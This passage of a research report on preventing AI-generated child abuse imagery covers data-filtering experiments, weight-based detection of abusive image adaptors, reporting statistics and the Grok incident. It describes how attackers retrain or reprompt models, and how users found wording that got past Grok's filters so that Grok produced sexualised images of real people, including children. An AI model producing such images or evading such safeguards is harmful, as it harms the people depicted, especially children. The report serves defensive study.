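Creţu and colleagues' filter missed some children, probably including some who wore glasses. If so, the filtered models were trained on a few examples of children wearing glasses, the combination being tested. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* by removing every example of the combination they tested.

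The training data came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It contained 4,000 pictures of blond people without glasses and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with glasses whose hair was not blond. No picture showed a blond person wearing glasses, but the models could still generate such pictures.

Raising the number of pictures with glasses from 750 to 1,000 increased the share of generated images showing the combination from about 0.1% to 1.5%. By Creţu and colleagues' measure, the number of attempts needed fell from 2,995 to 199.

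A second experiment suggests that this threshold is a poor guide to safety. Kale and colleagues replaced blond hair with black and generated images with a different method, designed to bring out the combination. With 250 pictures of people wearing glasses, 27% of the results showed it, so an attacker would need only 10 attempts. With 64 pictures, 9% still did, so an attacker would need 32.

The hair colour also changed between the two experiments, so they don't isolate the effect of the generation method. Kale and colleagues nonetheless distinguish between what a model tends to produce and what it can produce when someone tries to bring it out. A test that samples only a model's usual output could find almost nothing and miss an ability that a determined user would uncover.

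They conclude that partial cleaning may work, but only if developers remove nearly all of the unwanted content. It is also unclear whether the result depends on the number of pictures left or on their share of the data. Sixty-four pictures made up about 1.6% of Kale and colleagues' smallest training set. The pictures of children left in CC3M were a smaller share of that dataset, but there were at least 9,800 of them.

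### From glasses to abuse imagery

Creţu and colleagues used images of children wearing glasses as a proxy for CSAM, which they concede is more complex. Glasses change a small part of a face, whereas abuse imagery can involve bodies, poses and several people. Most of the images in the study showed faces, and any visible bodies were clothed. The researchers did not test images without faces, which offenders may prefer because they make victims harder to identify. They also concede that a model's abilities may differ between the proxy and CSAM, but they cannot lawfully test this.

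These differences suggest that the proxy overstates how easily a model could produce the real material. The relative effect of filtering may still carry over better than the number of attempts. Suppose the chance of success is the chance of drawing a child multiplied by the chance of drawing the other element correctly. If filtering halves the first, it halves the product, however hard the second is. An attacker who needed 149 attempts before filtering, at a success rate of 2%, would need 299 after it. That would be a bigger obstacle than 12 attempts, but still a small one for someone who can run the model for an evening. This calculation assumes that the two chances can be multiplied, which fails if the two elements interfere with each other.

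Other differences suggest that the proxy understates the danger. The models were small, used a design from 2022, and produced images only 256 pixels wide. Creţu and colleagues expect newer designs and larger training sets to make it easier for models to combine the concepts. They also retrained their models on ordinary pictures of children, while some offenders use actual abuse images, which contain the whole illegal combination.

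Actual misuse is more direct evidence for the conclusion about open-weight models. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models specialised for making it, come from open-source models. But such cases rarely show how a model became able to produce this material. It may have combined separate concepts, learned from CSAM that its developer failed to remove, or learned from an offender's own images.

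Creţu and colleagues also warn that their measure can show that a defence is too weak but not that it is strong enough. Twelve attempts are clearly too few, but even if a better filter raised the number to 10,000, an attacker could generate that many images in a little over eight hours at three seconds each. The developer also would not know whether someone else had a better attack. Even the definition of success is uncertain, since raters sometimes disagreed about whether an image showed a child. Creţu and colleagues suggest judging a defence by whether offenders would still find the model useful, which would require research on what offenders collect.

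### Filtering as one layer

Thorn never presented filtering as sufficient on its own, and calls for "layered sets of interventions" in its guidance. Its advice is still in tension with the experiments. Thorn expects separating depictions of children from adult sexual content to have a significant impact and recommends it specifically for open models, where Creţu and colleagues found the least protection.

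Thorn also wants to stop a model from producing abuse imagery by accident, in response to an innocent prompt, but Creţu and colleagues tested only deliberate attempts. An innocent user doesn't retrain the model or search for a better prompt, so a filter could prevent many accidents even if it barely slowed an attacker.

Removing known CSAM also has a purpose besides changing what a model can do. A survivor may object to images of their abuse remaining in a training set, even if the model can never reproduce them. Kale and colleagues urge developers to ask survivors how they regard partial cleaning, which can leave such images in the set.

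Thorn also suggests a test that comes closer to the real risk than experiments with glasses, without generating anything illegal. A developer can check separately whether a model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces realistic depictions of children. A model that does both readily and combines concepts well may also be able to produce CSAM. This evidence is indirect, and Thorn notes that researchers are still working out when models can combine what they have learned. Still, a model that fails to produce one of the two elements is a safer candidate for release.

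The guidance acknowledges that overcleaning can reduce a model's other abilities, as the missing playgrounds later showed. Thorn recommends looking for ways to limit this loss, but developers must still decide how much quality to give up for a barrier that users of an open model can remove.

Later guidance covers more stages, with AISI calling for measures in model training, distribution and use. In December 2025 it published a protocol with Thorn, *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*. By January 2026, the UK government had faced a parliamentary question about making the protocol's recommendations mandatory for all AI developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thorn's *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* reports that a separate draft standard for child safety, from the engineering body IEEE, went to a ballot after a working group's vote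 in September 2025.

No one has yet measured how much filtering adds to the other defences a closed-weight service would normally run. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, and they call for experiments that combine it with those defences. Such an experiment could use the same proxy and count how many attempts get past the whole system.

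## Inspecting a model without generating anything

Creţu and colleagues found that a short round of further training undid most of what filtering had achieved. Anyone can save the result of such training as a small adaptor file and upload it. Some people make these files to produce CSAM, and sites that host models have to decide which files to publish. It may be a crime for them to check for CSAM in the obvious way, by loading the adaptor and looking at the pictures it makes.

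A site's one good chance to stop an adaptor is before anyone downloads it. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that the files are small and work offline, so people can share them privately and keep using them after the site removes them. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, some trained to reproduce the faces of known victims.

### What hosting sites check now

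The model-sharing site Civitai automatically checked the names, tags, metadata and sample images of uploaded models for signs of minors, but did not test what a model could produce before hosting it, according to Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025). In the year to April 2025, the site removed 258 models optimised for CSAM and blocked 380 attempts to upload one.

Civitai relied on user reports to find models that made abusive images. It asked for evidence that the reported model had made the image, so someone had to produce illegal material before the site would act. Civitai then added the model to a hash list to block later uploads. The image-software company Invoke used a similar list from Thorn. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues point out in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that lists of cryptographic hashes miss even slightly modified models.

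An adaptor's description is a poor substitute for a test because the uploader writes it. For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a 2026 paper from AISI, Africa, Heine and colleagues collected the descriptions and metadata of 63,288 image adaptors on one large site. Only 21% had a detailed record of their training. Another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word, which users put in a prompt to call up the adaptor's subject. IWF adds that people can remove all of this metadata.

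Where the law allows it, a site can automatically test a model by generating images with it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that tests whether apps on Hugging Face can make non-consensual intimate images of adults. The investigators had first tested nine leading models by hand with an AI-generated picture of a person, and seven undressed the person. Only 3% of the apps they audited showed any sign of checks on outputs. For CSAM, researchers have instead looked for evidence in the adaptor itself.

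### Gaussian probing

In April 2026, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues from MIT, Boston University and Thorn proposed a method called Gaussian probing in *Evaluation without Generation*. It needs no pictures of the forbidden subject. An earlier method that also generated no images needed a few such pictures, which ruled it out for CSAM.

An image generator normally starts from random noise and removes it in stages, guided by a prompt, until a picture emerges. Gaussian probing uses the noise and the early machinery but leaves out the prompt and the picture:

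1. The auditor loads the adaptor into the base model.
2. The auditor feeds the model random noise and no prompt.
3. Software records how selected internal layers respond at 30 stages of the process.
4. The auditor repeats this with more noise, up to 1,024 inputs, and averages the responses into one signature.
5. A simple classifier, trained on the signatures of known adaptors, assigns the new one to a category.

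In symbols, the signature of an adaptor Δ is

*S*(Δ) = (1/*m*) Σ *H*(Δ, *zᵢ*)

where *zᵢ* is the *i*th random input, *H* the recorded response and *m* the number of inputs. As *m* grows, the average settles towards a fixed value for each adaptor. If harmful and harmless adaptors have clearly different values, enough inputs will separate them. The mathematics doesn't show that they do differ, so that had to come from experiments.

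The researchers deliberately used random inputs. Searching for the inputs that best reveal a harmful adaptor might improve accuracy, but it could also lead to inputs that would generate CSAM, and a prosecutor might treat the search as evidence of intent.

### Controlled tests on legal content

Suriyakumar and colleagues first trained their own adaptors, some on adult sexual images and others on ordinary ones, for the base models Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev. They varied the training settings at random so that a classifier couldn't use them to tell the two kinds of adaptor apart. They compared Gaussian probing with a baseline that read a compressed copy of the adaptor's raw weights.

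Both methods separated the two groups almost perfectly when the test adaptors came from the same image collections as the training adaptors. In a harder test that held back one whole collection of each kind from training, raw weights did better on two of the three base models.

The researchers suspected that the raw weights were revealing which collection an adaptor came from, not whether its content was sexual. To check, they tested whether each method could tell apart adaptors trained on two different collections of ordinary images. A method that responds only to sexual content should not be able to do this. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, raw weights could tell the collections apart and Gaussian probing could not. On SDXL, Gaussian probing also seemed to pick up some information about the collection.

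They then tested both methods on about 1,000 SDXL adaptors from Civitai, roughly half of them sexual. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sexual adaptor a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Raw weights scored 0.920 and Gaussian probing scored 0.924. But the two groups of adaptors differed slightly in how they were trained, and the raw-weight classifier was relying on traces of those differences. When the researchers removed the traces without changing what the adaptors did, its score fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing scored 0.943.

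### The test on CSAM adaptors

The final test used adaptors specialised for CSAM. "Authorized entities" held these throughout, and the researchers say they never possessed the adaptors or any CSAM. The researchers deliberately left out who the entities were, what legal authority they had, and how anyone verified the adaptors. The ordinary and adult sexual adaptors came from Civitai.

Gaussian probing identified every CSAM adaptor. The last column below shows the 95% bound calculated from the number of adaptors tested, using the same method as for the jailbreak trials.

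| Base model | CSAM adaptors | Missed | Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | Under 1% | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | Under 1% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4.2% | 4% |

Zewe's MIT News article, *Ghassemi research*, describes the method as 100% accurate at identifying these adaptors. That figure is recall, which leaves out the method's false flags. The paper presents the result only as evidence that the groups are separable in this data, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in use.

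Even the bounds in the table may be too generous, because they assume that the adaptors are independent and typical. If one person made several, similar files could have been in both the training and test data. Outsiders can't check this because the details are secret. The CSAM adaptors also reached the researchers by a different route from the others, so the classifier might partly have learned to recognise where a file came from. The controlled tests make this less likely for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX than for SDXL.

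Raw weights did much worse at this task, with AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87. They contain a very large number of values, and 18 or even 74 examples are too few for the classifier to learn which ones matter.

The method also flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult sexual adaptors as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of these flags may be correct, since the adaptors' makers could have included abuse images in the training data. If so, the training labels for those adaptors were wrong, and the actual false positive rate is lower than the measured one.

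### Reading the weights directly

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues published a second method, which examines the weight changes stored in the adaptor file without running the model.

Each layer of an image generator takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. An adaptor changes the output by way of a grid of numbers, or matrix, written Δ*W*. Mathematicians can split any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

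Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern in the input, *v*, and adds one pattern to the output, *u*. The number *σ* gives the piece's strength, and the strongest piece comes first. The patterns are called singular vectors, and *u*₁ is the leading output vector. If an adaptor teaches a model to draw one subject, *u*₁ should roughly describe what the adaptor adds to the picture. Because *u*₁ is only a direction, it is the same however strongly the adaptor acts.

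The researchers calculated *u*₁ for 16 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, joined the results into one list of 12,480 numbers per adaptor, and trained a simple classifier on these lists. On the same adaptors, the output-side vectors gave an AUROC of 0.979 and the input-side vectors gave 0.822, which supports the idea that the subject shows up mainly in what the adaptor adds.

None of their adaptors involved CSAM or sexual content. The researchers used the age of the person shown as a harmless stand-in, much as Creţu and colleagues had used glasses. The main benchmark had 957 adaptors, each trained on one subject. Three hundred were trained on computer-generated faces of adults, youths or children, and the rest on animals and plants, scenes, objects, textures and land seen from above.

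| Task on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Tell adults, youths and children apart | 0.993 |
| Sort adaptors into seven subject categories | 0.976 |
| The same, with the labels shuffled | 0.50 |

The classifier had an AUROC of 0.976, but when it had to choose one of the seven categories, its accuracy averaged only 76% across them. Most of its mistakes were among similar natural images, such as birds and scenes. Age was the easiest category to recognise.

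The seven categories mostly came from different image collections, so Africa and colleagues also had to check whether the classifier was recognising collections rather than categories. Two collections included birds. A detector trained on one collection's birds recognised the other's with an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection it was trained on, compared with 0.957 when it was trained on both. The method therefore detects birds, but some of its accuracy comes from features of the collection.

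Most adaptors on a site would have nothing to do with children, so false alarms on these files matter. The researchers applied the age detector to 627 adaptors of birds, scenes and other subjects without people. It gave none of them a confident age label (a probability above 0.7). By the same 95% bound, the true false-alarm rate on files like these is probably below 0.5%. The detector's confidence was also low for 100 adaptors trained on people without any age label.

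The researchers also trained 270 adaptors on mixtures of adult and child faces. The detector's estimate of "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces, although its own training had included no mixtures.

Some adaptors hide their subject until a user enters a secret word. The team made 60 harmless adaptors of this kind, and the method still identified the hidden age group with an AUROC of 0.83. It did best on children, at 0.96, and worst on youths, at 0.68. The paper puts chance at 0.33, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the result for youths is weaker than the paper's comparison suggests.

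### Cost, access and robustness

| | Gaussian probing | Leading singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | The adaptor, the base model and a graphics processor | The adaptor file and an ordinary processor |
| What the detector learned from | Real CSAM adaptors held by authorised bodies | Harmless adaptors |
| CSAM adaptors tested | 126 | None |

Probing an adaptor with 1,024 inputs at 30 stages takes 30,720 runs of the model, about as much computing as making 1,024 pictures. Zewe calls the method relatively inexpensive, and it can be with fewer inputs. For security and cost reasons, Suriyakumar and colleagues used only four inputs per adaptor on FLUX and still missed nothing, although FLUX had the most false flags on ordinary adaptors. The singular-vector method needs only a calculation on a small file, so a site could run it on every upload.

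Whether to run the model also matters legally. Suriyakumar told MIT News that his team "never run the model all the way to the end", and nobody converts the internal numbers into a picture. But US law treats stored data that can be converted into an image as a visual depiction, so a site would want legal advice on where to stop the run and what data to save. Reading the weights without running the model avoids that question, though possessing the model file itself may be illegal under the UK's new offence.

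Africa and colleagues compared their method with Gaussian probing on harmless adaptors. Theirs was better at recognising age, with an AUROC of 0.993 against 0.967, and slightly worse at telling the seven categories apart, with 0.976 against 0.986. The comparison probably understates how well Gaussian probing works, because they used their own version, which read only one internal layer, and Suriyakumar and colleagues had found that combining several layers worked better. Using both methods together raised the share of correct category choices to about 90%, which suggests that each picks up something the other misses.

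Suriyakumar and colleagues found raw weights fragile, while Africa and colleagues report that their score stayed at 0.97 or higher under every alteration they list. The results probably differ because *u*₁ discards the superficial traces that caused the raw-weight classifier's errors. It is less clear whether *u*₁ would also work with only a few dozen CSAM adaptors to learn from. With three harmless adaptors per category, its AUROC was about 0.87.

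Each team tested its method mainly against attacks it had thought of. Africa and colleagues mention two other moderately effective ways to evade their method, but withhold the details. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask anyone who finds a weakness in Gaussian probing to report it privately, because organisations may already be starting to use the method with Thorn.

### What a site can do with a flag

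Suppose a site receives 10,000 adaptors, ten of them made for CSAM. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 110 flags, and 9% of them are correct. If it wrongly flagged 4.2% of the rest, which is the rate for ordinary FLUX adaptors, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

Reviewers can't judge a flagged model by looking at it, as they can with items flagged by most other filters, because it is a file of numbers and they can't generate a picture to see what it does. They can instead check the sample images, the description and the uploader's history, or pass the file to the police. A site might reasonably refuse to host an adaptor on a strong score alone, because the uploader loses little, but it would need more evidence before accusing anyone. A flag could also weaken the site's defence to the UK's image-generator offence, because the site might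 no longer be able to say that it didn't know about the file.

The age detector would also falsely flag an adaptor made for illustrating children's books, because it detects children rather than abuse. A site could look for adaptors that score highly for both children and adult sexual content, which resembles Thorn's advice to test a model for each separately. Neither team has tested that combination.

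Suriyakumar and colleagues also warn that screening could drift towards censorship without clear policies and human oversight. A detector that works for CSAM could be retrained to find adaptors for legal pornography or political satire.

Screening also misses files that never pass through a cooperative site, such as those on the forum that IWF examined. Police could still use either method to sort seized files. The singular-vector method would suit that work because it needs no description and little equipment.

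### General models and deployed filters

Both methods check for changes that specialised training makes to a base model. They don't show what the base model can produce by itself. A general image generator has no adaptor to inspect, so a site that screened every adaptor perfectly could still host a base model that makes CSAM when prompted.

Extending the methods to base models would be difficult. Civitai holds thousands of adaptors for the same few base models, which gives a classifier many comparable examples. There are far fewer base models, they differ in design, and nobody has a reliable list of which ones can produce CSAM. Zewe reports that the MIT team plans to study whether Gaussian probing can work on base models. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining several image-free checks, including inspection of a model's parameters,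 but again for fine-tuned models. It leaves controlled experiments to future work.

The two methods also don't measure how well a filter works. A provider that checks prompts and outputs still needs to know how many violating requests get past those checks, and it can't learn that from the contents of an adaptor.

### Adaptors for extremist content

Neither team tested adaptors specialised for extremist content. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a related technique for text models, which detects adaptors that someone has secretly trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detector used only statistics of the weight changes, and it separated poisoned adaptors from clean ones perfectly on three small language models. But it was built to recognise a hidden trigger, and an adaptor trained openly on extremist speeches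 needn't contain one.

Image-free checks are also less necessary for extremist content than for CSAM, because a site can usually load a suspected extremist adaptor and look at what it produces. Suriyakumar and colleagues still see a use for these checks on subjects such as hate speech, where they could spare reviewers from reading or viewing large amounts of disturbing output. Example adaptors would be easier to obtain than for CSAM, since researchers in many countries could lawfully train their own.

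The harder problem would be deciding what to flag. Inspecting an adaptor's weights can show that it produces images of a militant group's flags and uniforms, but a recruiter and a film's art department might both want such an adaptor, and their files could look much the same.

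## What reports, audits and incidents show after release

Tests before release estimate what a model might do, and after release hotlines, regulators and researchers can record what people did with it. Those records can contradict a developer's claims about its filters, but the most often quoted numbers are easy to misread.

### What NCMEC's 1.5 million reports contain

*Generative AI (GAI)*, from the US reporting hub NCMEC, lists 4,700 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports had nothing to do with generated images, so the 22-fold rise from 2024 does not show an equal rise in those images.

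| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | over 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies found in training data, excluding Amazon's reports | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
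| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to classify | over 133,000 |

Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM account for roughly one report in 200. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a broader figure of 182,000 for offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate it, about 12% of the AI-related total and under 1% of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received that year. This figure matches the sum of the three rows about users and CSAM files.

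Even the 182,000 includes both filter successes and filter failures. If a service catches a user uploading an abuse image to edit and refuses the request, it must still report the user. NCMEC's breakdown doesn't separate those blocked attempts from those that produced an image. A company that improves its upload check may therefore send NCMEC more reports while its model makes fewer illegal images.

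In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and press coverage described a flood of AI-made abuse images. The confusion lasted about six months, until Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that, according to Amazon, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and all were matches between training data and hashes of known CSAM. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to the reporting form, which has a single "Generative AI" box that companies tick for anything from a generated image to an old one in a training set.

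Many of those matches were probably also wrong. Amazon said it had deliberately set a loose threshold that produced "a high percentage of false positives". That makes sense for cleaning training data, since a developer loses almost nothing by discarding a harmless picture, but much less sense for reports that go to the police. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its hash, so NCMEC couldn't separate the real finds from the errors. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that Amazon would not have enough information to make the reports actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

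Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM are "very low-volume" two months before NCMEC published its breakdown in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The breakdown supports what she wrote about Amazon, but 182,000 reports are harder to call low-volume, even if many describe attempts.

The box also misses a lot of AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies labelled only about 11,000. The total therefore includes both overcounting and undercounting, so a simple discount can't correct it.

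### The IWF's counts

The IWF has a more direct measure, because its analysts check each file to decide whether it is illegal in the UK. The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

These figures cover only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) points out, and that affects the trend. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) give several measures for the two previous years. The still-image count in the last row comes from subtracting the videos.

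| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | more than 260 times as many |
| Still images | about 7,000 | about 4,600 | down about a third |

The subtraction gives slightly more still images for 2025 than the 4,512 in the later comparison, so the IWF may have counted a little differently. Still images had fallen in 2025, which made that year a low baseline. The count for the first half of 2026 was far higher than in 2025 but still somewhat below the total for 2024.

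The IWF thinks offenders may have moved from images to videos in 2025, when several open-source video models came out. It also cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports. A decision to search a single large forum could change a year's total. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites an IWF study that found over 20,000 suspected AI-generated explicit images on one dark-web forum in one month of 2023, about a quarter of them illegal.

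Children's own reports are a third source. In the first half of 2026, UK children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these fakes may come from ordinary image editing. The figure depends on how many children know about the reporting service and are willing to use it, not on where analysts search.

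### Why reports can rise without more abuse

The number of reports is roughly a product of three quantities:

reports = illegal items × share that someone detects × share of those that they report

If companies double both the share of abusive items they detect and the share of those detections they report, reports quadruple with no change in abuse. In a real example, online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after the REPORT Act made such reports compulsory. NCMEC attributes the increase to the Act and considers the new figure a more realistic picture of trafficking that was already happening.

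Better detection and reporting probably don't explain all of the increase in AI-generated CSAM. A rise from 13 videos to 3,443 is unlikely to result from changes in search habits alone, particularly in a year when the tools for making such videos became widely available. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM.

But none of these totals can measure one company's filter. Calculating the filter's recall requires knowing how many violating requests the company received and how many it answered. Hotline staff usually see only the finished file, often with no sign of which model made it. Many files come from downloaded models that have no filter, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that "there is no central authority" over these models. A company that never looks for abuse also has nothing to report, so a low count could reflect either a good filter or no filter.

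Incomplete reports make this worse. NCMEC lists 12 companies that each sent at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out of more than half of them the information needed to show where the offence took place. The list includes Amazon AI Services, xAI and the maker of Character.AI. Amazon's and xAI's reports improved in early 2026.

### Grok's safeguards before December 2025

Outsiders could learn more about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because many of its replies were public. Users of the social network X can tag the @Grok account in a thread, and everyone can see its response. In late December 2025, people used it to undress and sexualise real people in photographs, including children.

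The most detailed official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses, and X Corp., xAI's sister company, runs X. xAI told the commissioner that it already had prompt and output filters, including classifiers that checked for key words, as well as content moderation and hash lists from NCMEC and others. Its policies prohibited sexualising children and showing real people in a pornographic way.

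As described, this resembles what Google told eSafety about Gemini. A regulator that had asked xAI only which tools it used would have had little reason to expect what happened next.

The risk assessments were a better warning sign:

- X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, the image model it adopted in December 2024. It didn't update the assessment for Aurora's successor, Grok Imagine, until March 2026, eight months after the new model came out.
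- xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which it regarded as just another way to reach existing services. The commissioner disagreed, because @Grok posts its images in public.
- xAI did consider that someone might make images for sexual exploitation, but rated even the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk because of its safeguards.

X also had to assess risks under the EU's Digital Services Act. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item".

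On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted. According to the two companies, "adversarial users" then found harmless-sounding wording that got past the safeguards. The companies say they learned of the problem on 28 December.

### How many images Grok made

Three groups sampled Grok's public images, and each counted something different.

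| Who counted | What they examined | Sexualised or scantily dressed people | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Grok's posts over nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, of women | Not part of this estimate |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, 29 December to 8 January | 65%, or about 3 million | 101 sexualised images, or about 23,000 in total |
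| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% in "minimal attire" | 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, sexualised or not |

The New York Times (2026) described its figure as conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, extrapolated its figure from a sample classified with the help of software, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Computer Weekly reports that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, began with 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. The 53% figure from AI Forensics covers people in minimal attire, which could include swimsuits, so it is not a rate of violations.

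The estimate for children is based on the 101 images reported in Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. If the sample was random, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification is a larger source of uncertainty, because software and reviewers had to judge both age and sexual content. Vergnolle writes that Grok made at least 23,000 CSAM images, but that figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and it counts sexualised images of children, a broader category than CSAM in law.

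The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the number, but it concluded that CSAM and intimate images made without consent were present on the companies' platforms. Neither company denied this.

The companies' own counts were far less informative. By 6 March, X Corp. had removed 126 posts reported by Canadian users that it identified as CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar count for its separate Grok app. User reports had been just as uninformative at Google, which received two sets about Gemini, of 86 and 258 reports, and could not say how many were correct.

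### What xAI changed

On 8 January, 11 days after the companies say they learned of the problem, xAI stopped the @Grok account from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limited its image tool to paying subscribers. On 14 January it applied the same block to its other versions of Grok. It also refined its classifiers, and the companies searched for images already online. The commissioner considered the delay too long.

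X Corp. reported that violations fell by about half. The commissioner objected that nobody outside the company knew the starting number. If it was in the millions, half would still be an enormous failure. AI Forensics' samples suggest a larger improvement, since the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from over half to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January. A fall in the share matters more than a fall in the number, because limiting a tool to subscribers reduces the number of bad images even if the filter works no better.

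Removal was slower. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still public.

xAI later told the commissioner about further measures, including better detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing. It ended image generation for non-paying users in one part of its own app and restricted it in another. The commissioner found in June that the companies had still not shown that their safeguards worked.

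### Findings and allegations about Grok

By early December 2026, official conclusions about Grok were still few:

| Body | Position |
|---|---|
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Found in June that X Corp. and xAI broke privacy law; complaint not resolved |
| Ofcom, UK | Investigation open since 12 January; no provisional decision as of its October update |
| European Commission | Investigation undecided as of 3 December |

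The Canadian finding covers consent and privacy, not whether anyone broke criminal law on CSAM. The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show it was safe. They refused but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits of their safeguards, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The commissioner has no power to order them to comply. The audits could be useful if they include error rates, which xAI has not provided so far.

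When Ofcom (2026) opened its case, it referred to reports of images that "may amount to" CSAM or intimate image abuse. In October, it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). Ofcom had found that some accounts without an age check could see pornography on X, but that problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it.

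Other claims remain allegations. A lawsuit accuses xAI of training its model on CSAM, and another complaint alleges that the company left out industry-standard safeguards. The Washington Post reported, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle lists these claims alongside established facts and concludes that the missing safeguards "were removed, or never built" for speed and market value, but no regulator has made that finding about xAI's motives.

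### Whether a test could have caught the failure

A lawful test before release would very probably have found the problem, because Grok also undressed adults. Testers could have asked it to undress adults in AI-generated pictures, as AI Forensics did with other models, or in photographs of people who had agreed to take part. If a system will undress an adult stranger on request, only its ability to recognise age protects a child, and xAI could have tested that separately with ordinary photographs.

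A small trial would have been another option. If trial users had behaved as the public did, with 65% of images sexualised, a reviewer who looked at three random images would have had a 96% chance of seeing at least one sexualised image. The reviewer would have had to look at about 590 images for a 95% chance of seeing a sexualised image of a child. The adult images would therefore have given a warning long before the reviewer was likely to see a potentially illegal one.

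Tests before release might still have missed the problem. Part of the surge came from people copying one another in public, so trial users might have behaved better. A fixed list of explicit prompts might also have missed the indirect wording that users found within days. Testers who changed their prompts in response to refusals would have had a better chance of finding it.

The button let users open other people's photographs in an editor with one click, and @Grok showed the results to an audience. Any test would have had to cover both changes, so testing the model alone would not have been enough. xAI reasoned that @Grok offered nothing new because the underlying image tools already existed. The commissioner concluded that the companies could probably have prevented the harm by building strong safeguards before launch, at comparable cost.

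### Companion apps with fewer safeguards

xAI had many of the usual tools and used them badly. eSafety's findings on four AI companion apps, published in March 2026, show what happens when smaller developers lack the tools altogether. Their incomplete checks on prompts and outputs are only part of it.

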